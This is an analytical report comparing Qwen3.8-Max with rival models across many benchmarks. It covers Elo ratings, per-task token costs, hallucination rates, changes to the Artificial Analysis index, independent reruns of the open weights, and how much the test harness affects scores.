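Artificial Analysis grades the work by comparing two models' submissions for the same task, randomly labeled A and B. One of three judge models receives the task, the reference files and both submissions, and picks the better submission. Artificial Analysis turns these choices into Elo-style ratings. In the August version, it set the level of human experts at 1,000.

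Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.8-Max a rating of 1,739, which is 468 points above Qwen3.7-Max. On the usual Elo scale, the new model should win about 94 of 100 comparisons with the old one and about 58 of 100 with Kimi K3, which had 1,685.

The published ratings for the same model differ slightly from one source to the next:

| Model | 16 June | 17 July | 24 July | Qwen3.8-Max's launch | Later in August |
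|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | not released | not released | 1,861 | 1,852 | 1,846 |
| Fable 5 | 1,818 | 1,760 | 1,747 | no figure | 1,743 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not released | 1,748 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Qwen3.8-Max | not released | not released | not released | 1,739 | 1,739 |
| Kimi K3 | not released | 1,668 | no figure | 1,685 | no figure |

In its figures for 24 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5 by 114 points. Fable 5's rating fell 75 points over the summer without any announced change to the model. Artificial Analysis fits all the ratings together, so comparisons with a new model change which ratings best fit the results. If a model loses to a new one more often than expected, its rating falls, and the ratings of its earlier opponents may change too.

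This probably also explains a disagreement about Qwen3.8-Max's rank. The Decoder reported that only Opus 5 was rated higher, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* also puts Fable 5 ahead, by four points. That lead corresponds to about 506 wins in 1,000 comparisons, so the order hardly matters. GPT-5.6 Sol must have fallen below 1,739 by then, since only the two Claude models ranked higher, but it was nine points above that in July, so Qwen3.8-Max, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are best treated as level.

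These results fit Alibaba's own figures for office work better than they fit the Agent Arena ranking, where Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were clearly ahead.

AI models judge the work in GDPval-AA, so its ratings call for caution. Under the rating formula, a model with 1,739 points should beat a human expert's work in about 99 of 100 comparisons. Clients may not choose the model's work that often, because a judge model can easily reward a well-formatted report that contains a mistake an expert would catch.

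### Cheap tokens, expensive tasks

Qwen3.8-Max reached this level by taking 64 turns per task on GDPval-AA, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max. Its input token use rose even more, to 15 times that of Qwen3.7-Max, because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn.

If the instructions and files take up p tokens at the start, and each turn adds d tokens to the history, the total input over n turns is:

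total input = n × p + d × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Suppose that a task starts with 9,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000. These sizes are invented, but they reproduce the reported increase:

| Input tokens | 14 turns | 64 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material, sent at every turn | 126,000 | 576,000 |
| Earlier turns, sent again | 182,000 | 4,032,000 |
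| Total | 308,000 | 4,608,000 |

The number of turns rises by a factor of 4.6, but total input rises by a factor of 15. The harness prompts a model to summarise its work, and drops the old messages, only when the conversation fills 70 percent of the model's context. Qwen3.8-Max has a context of about a million tokens, so it would not reach that point in this example.

Alibaba's discount for stored input reduces the effect. In the example, 135,000 of the 4.6 million tokens are new and cost $2 per million, or $0.27. The other 4.47 million are repeats and cost $0.25 per million, or $1.12. The input therefore costs about $1.39, compared with $9.22 at full price.

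The same calculation for Qwen3.7-Max gives an input cost of about $0.22 per task, at $2.50 per million new tokens and $0.50 per million stored ones. Input for a task therefore costs six times as much with Qwen3.8-Max, even though Alibaba lowered both prices and halved the one for stored input.

Across the whole index, which also includes tests with a single answer, the average cost per task roughly doubled, from $0.53 to $1.14. Kimi K3 cost less, at $0.86, even though Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with Alibaba's $2 and $6. Qwen3.8-Max also cost slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol had in July, but less than half as much as Fable 5.

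On Agent Arena, by contrast, Qwen3.8-Max was much cheaper per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis reports average costs, which a few very long runs can raise far more than the medians Arena reports. Arena's users probably also set shorter tasks. Qwen3.8-Max is therefore likely to be cheap for small jobs but much less so for jobs that take dozens of turns.

### More wrong answers

Qwen3.8-Max scored lower than its predecessor on two tests. It lost two points on AA-LCR, which could easily be chance because the test has only 100 questions. The ten-point drop on AA-Omniscience is more serious. That test measures factual knowledge and whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

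In August, AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A model can answer or decline. Its accuracy is the share of all the questions that it gets right, and its hallucination rate is:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly

Qwen3.8-Max was about as accurate as the previous model, at around 31 percent, but its hallucination rate rose from 23 to 40 percent, which means it guessed far more often when it didn't have the answer.

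The rate can mislead in comparisons between models, because it leaves out the questions that a model gets right. Kimi K3 had an accuracy of 46 percent and a hallucination rate of 51 percent, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Fable 5 had 65.4 and 63.6 percent, according to another page from Artificial Analysis (2026). For every 1,000 questions, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

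| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Share of full answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 310 | 159 | 531 | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 310 | 276 | 414 | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 460 | 275 | 265 | 63% |
| Fable 5 | 654 | 220 | 126 | 75% |

Fable 5 has the highest hallucination rate of the four models but gives fewer wrong answers than Qwen3.8-Max, because it answers far more questions correctly. Almost half of Qwen3.8-Max's full answers to these questions are wrong. The questions are hard by design, so its error rate in everyday use should be much lower, but anyone who uses it to look up facts still has good reason to give it a search tool.

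The 17-point rise in Qwen3.8-Max's hallucination rate lowered its Intelligence Index score by only about 0.7 points, because avoiding hallucination counted for 4 percent of the total in August. Its low accuracy had a larger effect. Accuracy counted for 8 percent, so Fable 5's higher accuracy put it about 2.8 points ahead of Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen3.8-Max's lower hallucination rate reduced that lead by about 0.9 points, so AA-Omniscience accounts for nearly two of the four points that separated the models at launch. Alibaba's own results on Humanity's Last Exam show the same weakness in knowledge.

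### Harder versions of the index

Artificial Analysis replaced much of the index between September and November. It released version 4.2 on 4 September, saying that the leading models were improving quickly and that it wanted harder tasks and more private tests, which developers cannot train on (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond and added two tests. In AA-Briefcase, a model works on tasks from business projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of files. GDP.pdf has questions about long professional documents, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers met them all in 28.2 percent of attempts.

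Later that month, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, which replaced τ³-Banking with a private set of tasks from AutomationBench, the business software test that Alibaba also used. The new version also replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 39.9 percent.

The scores on version 4.3 show a much wider gap:

| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
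|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | between 42 and 47 | −10 to −15 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 | 40 (open checkpoint) | −16 |

The range for Kimi K3 follows from its rank. It was one of the top two open-weight models, ahead of GLM-5.3 Flash at 42, but not among the leaders that scored 47 or more without a tie. Qwen3.8-Max fell from second among open models in August to fourth after Z.ai released two stronger ones.

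Version 5.0 followed in October with even harder programming and science tests. For example, Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 CritPt problems because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. Scores should therefore be lower for every model.

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* shows that by December, the September snapshot of Qwen3.8-Max had a score of 34 on version 5.0.2, below the median of 44 for comparable models. The snapshot cost $10.03 per task and took 43.3 minutes, compared with a median of 11.7 minutes.

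Artificial Analysis has not rescored every older model. On 2 November, only 15 of the 110 models in machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's gallery had a version 5.0 score (Raschka, 2026). Artificial Analysis's page for the open Qwen checkpoint has no version 5 score either.

The best stand-in for Fable 5 is its successor, Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the newer model a score of 50, apparently on version 5, since it had scored 53 on version 4.3. Fable 5 was three points behind Fable 5.1 in September. If that gap held, Fable 5 would score about 47, which is 13 points more than the Qwen snapshot. This is a rough estimate, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have no equally close stand-in.

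Qwen's cost advantage over Anthropic also nearly disappeared. Fable 5.1 cost $10.85 per task, only 8 percent more than the Qwen snapshot, although Anthropic charges five times as much for input and more than eight times as much for output. The snapshot processed 14.6 billion input tokens during the tests and produced 151 million output tokens. At Alibaba's prices, the output cost about $900 and the input at least $3,650, assuming every input token qualified for the lower rate for stored input.

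### Why the gap grew

Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the index can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Here the change in tests is probably the main cause, because Artificial Analysis cut the weight of the two tests on which Qwen3.8-Max had done best:

| Version | GDPval-AA | τ³-Banking | Both together | Private tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 20% | 14% | 34% | 20% |
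| 4.2 | 10% | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| 4.3 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 45% |
| 5.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | at least 45% |

The new weights are arguably no more correct than the old ones, and a business that needs customer service or office work would do better to look at the results for those tasks than at the total. The new index still tests office work through AA-Briefcase, which uses longer projects. The new tests are also generally harder than the ones they replaced.

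Harder tests also tend to reveal differences between models that score about the same on easier ones, such as GPQA Diamond. In Alibaba's own table, Qwen3.8-Max narrowly led Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified but trailed it by a wide margin on the harder OSWorld 2.0.

The greater weight given to **private tests** may also have contributed to Qwen3.8-Max's fall in the ranking. The tasks in GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking are public, so a developer could train a model on them, and that model would fall in the ranking as private tests gained weight. But the private tests also cover different skills, and Qwen3.8-Max had already shown a weakness in August on AA-Omniscience, which is private. Its fall is therefore not evidence that Alibaba trained on the test material.

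The lack of image input probably explains part of the gap on version 4.3, where Artificial Analysis tested the text-only open checkpoint. The score of 56 belongs to the hosted model. On GDP.pdf, models that accept images see pictures of the pages, while other models get only the extracted text. That test can't have affected the index much. Even if the open checkpoint had scored zero on it and the hosted model had matched GPT-5.6 Sol's 28.2 percent, the difference would account for only 2.8 points on the index.

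The loss could be greater on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, which together made up a quarter of version 4.3. Alibaba trained the hosted model to look at its own work, such as a finished slide, and correct it. The open checkpoint can't do this, and judges who see the files as images may notice the difference.

The version 5 result suggests that image input doesn't fully explain the gap with Fable 5.1. The September snapshot accepts images and had extra training, yet it trailed Fable 5.1 by 16 points on version 5, compared with 13 points for the open checkpoint on version 4.3.

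**The new harness** matters less. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 in mini-SWE-agent instead of Terminus 2. Qwen3.8-Max may be weaker in that harness, since Alibaba got a better DeepSWE score in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. But Terminal-Bench counts for only 10 percent of the index, so a ten-point loss would lower the total by one point.

**Newer competitors** affect only the comparison with the median. Artificial Analysis compares a closed model with others in its price class, and Qwen3.8-Max is in the highest class. By December, that class included models that had not existed in August. Scoring ten points below the median shows that Qwen3.8-Max had quickly fallen behind, but not that it was weaker than its rivals when it came out. The version 4.3 results are better evidence of how it compared at release, because they include Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same models Alibaba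 had compared it with.

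## What did others find once the weights could be downloaded?

NVIDIA reran four of the tests in Alibaba's table on the open checkpoint. The scores it got matched Alibaba's on GPQA Diamond, came within three points on two others, and were more than ten points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Other testers gave the model new tasks, often through Alibaba's paid service. Qwen3.8-Max usually trailed Fable 5 on these, but whether it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 varied from test to test.

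### What the weights allow outsiders to check

No change of settings will let the open checkpoint take images, because its files contain no parameters for vision, according to vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide from the makers of software for running models. Outsiders can therefore check Alibaba's 55 rows on images, video and computer use only through Alibaba's own service. The 31 text rows are easier to check, but many of them need more than the weights:

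| Alibaba's scores | What else a rerun needs |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, IFBench | the public questions and a short scoring program |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE 1.1 | the public tasks, with Alibaba's harness and time limits |
| PaperBench, PLawBench, $OneMillion-Bench | the same closed grader model |
| MRCR v2, 256K | a context above the native 262,144 tokens, to leave room for reasoning |
| SWE-bench Pro | Alibaba's corrected tasks |
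| FrontierSWE | the other models' raw marks, which determine a dominance score |
| five in-house tests | Alibaba's own tasks |

DeepSWE is a good candidate for a rerun because its official leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent, the harness in which Qwen3.8-Max did worse. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard runs each model on the full set four times and counts running out of time or context as a failure. Under those rules, Qwen3.8-Max should score below the 56.6 in Alibaba's table.

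A rerun also takes a lot of hardware. At full precision, each parameter uses 16 bits, or two bytes, so the model's 2.4 trillion parameters fill about 4.8 terabytes. vLLM lists 24 of NVIDIA's B300 processors for this version, 16 for an 8-bit version and eight for a 4-bit one.

Slow hardware can lower a score. In one of vLLM's trials on eight processors, a single user received 101 tokens per second, but 128 simultaneous users received 18.3 each. The model can write about 132,000 tokens in two hours at the lower speed, roughly half of what Qwen recommends allowing for reasoning on hard agentic work. A tester who runs many tasks at once could therefore record failures that would not have occurred on a faster server.

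### NVIDIA's reruns

On 27 August, NVIDIA (2026) released a compressed version of the open checkpoint, which stores most parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. To show what the compression costs, NVIDIA tested both versions:

| Benchmark | Alibaba's figure | NVIDIA, 16-bit | NVIDIA, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.6 | 92.55 | 92.58 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 43.6 | 41.43 | 40.55 |
| IFBench | 82.8 | 79.93 | 81.73 |
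| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86.6 | 76.03 | 76.40 |
| SciCode | no figure | 54.44 | 56.21 |
| AA-LCR | no figure | 71.50 | 71.63 |

The GPQA Diamond scores agree almost exactly. Vals AI's 93.7 for the hosted model is only about two questions higher, so the hosted and open versions seem equally good at this kind of question.

On Humanity's Last Exam, NVIDIA's score is 2.2 points lower than Alibaba's, or about 54 questions on the full set. NVIDIA limited each response to 131,072 tokens, which may have cut off some long attempts. Some questions also include images, which the open checkpoint cannot process. On IFBench, the gap is 2.9 points, or about nine of the 300 requests. The 4-bit version scored 1.8 points higher than the original, although compression should not improve a model, so chance could also explain much of the gap with Alibaba's figure. Even NVIDIA's lower score is well above the 63.5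 that Alibaba lists for Fable 5.

Alibaba's Terminal-Bench score is 10.6 points higher than NVIDIA's, a difference of about nine of the 89 tasks. An unlucky run probably doesn't explain the gap, because NVIDIA's two versions scored within half a point of each other. Their scores match 203 and 204 successes in 267 attempts, which would be three attempts per task.

The harness and the time limit are more likely causes. Alibaba used Claude Code and allowed five hours per task, while NVIDIA names neither its harness nor its limit. The hosted model could also be better at agentic work than the weights Alibaba released. Running the open checkpoint with Alibaba's settings would show which explanation is right. Until then, 86.6 is best treated as the model's score in a favourable setup. NVIDIA's score would put Qwen3.8-Max well behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, although Alibaba took those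 models' scores from the best harness it could find.

### Engineering judgement

Code can pass every test and still be wrong to release. For example, a password manager might have every feature the customer asked for but display saved passwords in plain text. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) at the data company Surge AI tested whether models notice such problems in *sudo L7*. "L7" is a common grade for a staff engineer, a senior programmer who often gets vague requests such as "make this faster".

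The benchmark has 60 tasks, 38 of them in private codebases that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. Each task has a hidden list of criteria, typically 22. A grader model, GPT-6 Sol, reads the record of the model's work, runs the code and marks each criterion. An attempt passes only if it meets all the criteria in the two most serious classes, about six per task. More than half of these serious criteria concern something other than working code, for example whether the model's final report mentions a check it never ran.

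These are the results for Qwen3.8-Max and some competitors on 13 November, with three attempts per task:

| Model | Pass rate | Passes in 180 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 52.2% | 94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.9% | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.2% | 58 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 16.7% | 30 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16.1% | 29 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.2% | 22 |

Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro are not on the leaderboard. The nearest substitute is Fable 5.1, which came out about a month after Qwen3.8-Max and passed almost twice as often. Even if each model's three attempts at a task always had the same outcome, leaving only 60 independent results per model, the gap would still be about two standard errors.

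The 4.5-point lead over Kimi K3 is much less certain, with a standard error of at least 3.7 points. Qwen3.8-Max also ran in Alibaba's own harness, Qwen Code, while Kimi K3 ran in OpenCode, a general one. On DeepSWE, Kimi K3 was 10.9 points ahead, according to the two developers' own figures.

Grading errors add to the uncertainty. In a trial of three other grader models, each agreed with a software engineer on 85 to 86 percent of criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. A single disputed verdict can turn a pass into a failure. If a human would dispute 15 percent of verdicts at random, only 38 percent of attempts graded on six serious criteria would have no disputed verdicts (0.85⁶).

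### Professional work and expert readers

Several tests in *Benchmarks*, Surge AI's collection of leaderboards, include Qwen3.8-Max and the rivals from its launch. The Tuesday Work Index, a composite of Surge's work-related tests, comes from a separate Surge post about the model.

| Test | Qwen3.8-Max | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB: Healthcare | 4.8% | 11.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
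| DAYJOB: Finance | 8.8% | 18.3% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| GDP.xlsx (spreadsheets) | 20.3% | no score | no score | 10.3% | 13.4% |
| Tuesday Work Index | 58.7 | 66.8 | 66.7 | no score | 56.5 |
| Antidote (rating) | 985 | 1,099 | 1,027 | 1,091 | 1,077 |
| Hemingway-bench (rating) | 1,009 | 1,110 | 1,057 | 1,073 | 1,069 |

In the DAYJOB tests, an agent gets long, realistic jobs and must work out for itself what needs doing. Fable 5 passed about twice as often as Qwen3.8-Max in both healthcare and finance. On Alibaba's own office benchmark, CoWorkBench, the two models were only 1.1 points apart.

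Strict marking can account for part of that contrast. In DAYJOB: Tax, where both Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 scored zero, an attempt has to reach 95 percent of the rubric to pass. Suppose a job has 20 requirements and a model must meet them all. A model that meets each one 95 percent of the time would pass 36 percent of jobs (0.95²⁰), while one that meets each 90 percent of the time would pass only 12 percent. A small difference in quality can therefore produce a large difference in pass rates. That difference matters to a client who needs the whole job right, but it doesn't mean Fable 5's work was twice as good.

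Qwen3.8-Max outscored Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on every work test in the table where they had scores. It matched GPT-5.6 Sol in healthcare but scored lower in finance and on the Tuesday Work Index.

Antidote ranks the models very differently, with Qwen3.8-Max behind all four rivals, including the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its graders are doctors, lawyers and engineers, who read every word of the answers to everyday questions and check the citations before grading. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 should win about 66 of 100 comparisons against Qwen3.8-Max, and Kimi K3 about 63.

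Arena's voters had ranked Qwen3.8-Max eight places above Kimi K3 for general chat at launch, but Antidote's graders look for errors. The difference suggests that Qwen3.8-Max's answers are pleasant to read but less reliable than they look. Qwen3.8-Max also did worse on Antidote than Qwen3.7-Max, which has a rating of 1,051, as it had on Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge.

Vals AI found a much stronger result on legal questions. Its page *Qwen 3.8 Max*, which reports tests run on the hosted model, ranks Qwen3.8-Max first of 23 models on the Access to Justice Benchmark, with 76.4 percent. This fits Alibaba's table, where the model ties with or beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on both legal tests. But the first-place ranking is the best of more than 30 results on the Vals AI page, and the model came last of 48 on another test.

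### Instructions, charts and mathematics

In Alibaba's table, Qwen3.8-Max leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 10.1 points on IFBench. Surge AI tested harder instructions with ComplexConstraints, where constraints depend on each other, apply only in certain conditions or have to be inferred from context. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.5 percent on this benchmark and Qwen3.8-Max scored 45.5 percent. The IFBench lead doesn't seem to carry over to the more complicated instructions that professionals give.

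Still, this was one of Qwen3.8-Max's better results. It scored 12 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max, and the whole test cost $119 to run, compared with $367 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A business that can check the output might reasonably accept the lower score for about a third of the price.

Surge AI's chart results are less favourable to Qwen3.8-Max than Alibaba's. The model scored 88.4 on CharXiv in Alibaba's table, but Surge reports only 29.1 percent on Chartography, against 45.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chartography covers specialised graphics such as the survival curves in medical studies. Qwen3.8-Max still scored nearly double the 15.8 percent of Qwen3.7-Plus, so its vision has improved, but Alibaba's lead on ordinary image tests is a poor guide to performance on expert charts.

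The gap is largest in research mathematics. On Riemann-bench, Qwen3.8-Max scored 15.2 percent, the same as its predecessor, while GPT-5.6 Sol is listed at 83.2 percent on Surge's leaderboard. The two scores may come from different rounds of testing, but that is unlikely to explain a 68-point gap. Alibaba's first table has no separate mathematics test, so readers of the model card would not learn of this weakness.

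### A contradictory result on clicking

The results for computer use conflict most sharply with Alibaba's figures. *PointerBench* (2026) tests whether a model can find small targets on a screen. Fable 5 succeeded 83.2 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7 percent, and Qwen3.8-Max 2.8 percent. On ScreenSpot Pro, a similar test in Alibaba's table, Qwen3.8-Max scored 84.5, between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

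A model that could hardly ever hit a small target would struggle to reach the 86.1 percent that Alibaba reports on OSWorld-Verified, so one of the tests may have been set up incorrectly. One possible cause is a mismatch in units. Some models give positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the screen. Such a model would give 500 as the horizontal position of a button in the middle of a screen 2,560 pixels wide. If the test treated that number as pixels, it would register a click 780 pixels too far to the left.

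Qwen3.7 Plus and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 also scored below 4 percent on PointerBench, which is consistent with a shared problem of this kind but doesn't prove one. Qwen3.8-Max's 2.8 percent is therefore weak evidence about its visual ability. Still, with so low a score, a developer who puts the model into an existing computer-use program should first check where its clicks land.

### How much the harness matters

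Alibaba ran many of its coding tests in Claude Code, so a reader might suspect that the model does well only there. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) gives a direct check. It has 70 problems in front-end programming, and each model attempted every problem three times in a harness called OpenHands. The researchers also tried a second harness:

| Model | Success in OpenHands | Success in second harness | Problems solved in all three OpenHands runs |
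|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | 57.6% | 56.7% | 27 of 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.7% | 45.7% | 14 of 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 46.7% | 28 of 70 |

In OpenHands, the three models are nearly level, with only two successes in 210 runs separating each from the next. In the second harness, Qwen3.8-Max leads by ten points because the other two models' scores fell while its own hardly changed. Kimi K3 is also much less consistent. It solved only half as many problems in all three runs, so users would have to retry more often.

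These results partly support Alibaba's in-house React test, where Qwen3.8-Max was well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.8-Max seems to be among the best of these models for web pages, but its lead depends on the harness.

*AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a test of knowledge engineering (organising facts so that software can use them), also found Qwen3.8-Max steady. It completed 32.1 percent of tasks in OpenCode, 32.8 in Codex and 32.4 in Claude Code. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 completed between 47 and 50 percent. In OpenCode, though, Qwen3.8-Max took 45 seconds and 28,400 tokens per success, compared with 212 seconds and 51,800 tokens for Opus 5.5. Its low prices matter most on short jobs like these, which took about three model calls per success.

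The harness made more difference on patent work. *PatentAgentBench* (2026) ran six models in each of four harnesses, and they averaged 30.3 in Claude Code and 24.1 to 25.4 in the other three. Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol all did best in Claude Code. This weakens the suspicion that Alibaba disadvantaged GPT-5.6 Sol by using Claude Code for its in-house coding tests. But the result may not carry over to programming, where OpenAI's own harness may still suit its model better.

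### Polite insults and the value of reasoning

On at least one test, the hosted model did best with reasoning turned off. The test, from *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong et al., 2026), measures whether models understand mock politeness, using scenes from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within days. Everyone present knows the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment implies that he is not the father.

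The models had to work out what the speaker meant, what individual listeners thought, and whether the remark was sincere, mocking or openly rude. Qwen3.8-Max scored 62.5 percent on the 791 public questions and Kimi K3 scored 66.8. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, led with 73.5. The leaderboard did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-Max scored 63.4, about seven questions more than its leaderboard result. The gain is too small to show that reasoning hurts, but there was no sign that reasoning helped. DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, gained ten points when it reasoned at maximum effort. Someone using Qwen3.8-Max to judge the tone of messages may therefore be able to turn reasoning off and avoid its cost.

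Qwen3.8-Max also graded part of this test, marking all the models' written descriptions of how listeners would react, including its own. It gave itself 49.8 percent and Kimi K3 53.4 percent. When Kang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader instead, the overall ranking was almost identical, so any favouritism had little effect.

The model's familiarity with the programme is a bigger concern. When Kang and colleagues renamed the characters in 508 questions but left the dialogue and relationships unchanged, Qwen3.8-Max's score on those questions fell from 67.9 to 58.2 percent. The model apparently relied in part on what it knew about the characters, so it would probably do worse at spotting a polite insult between people it knows nothing about.
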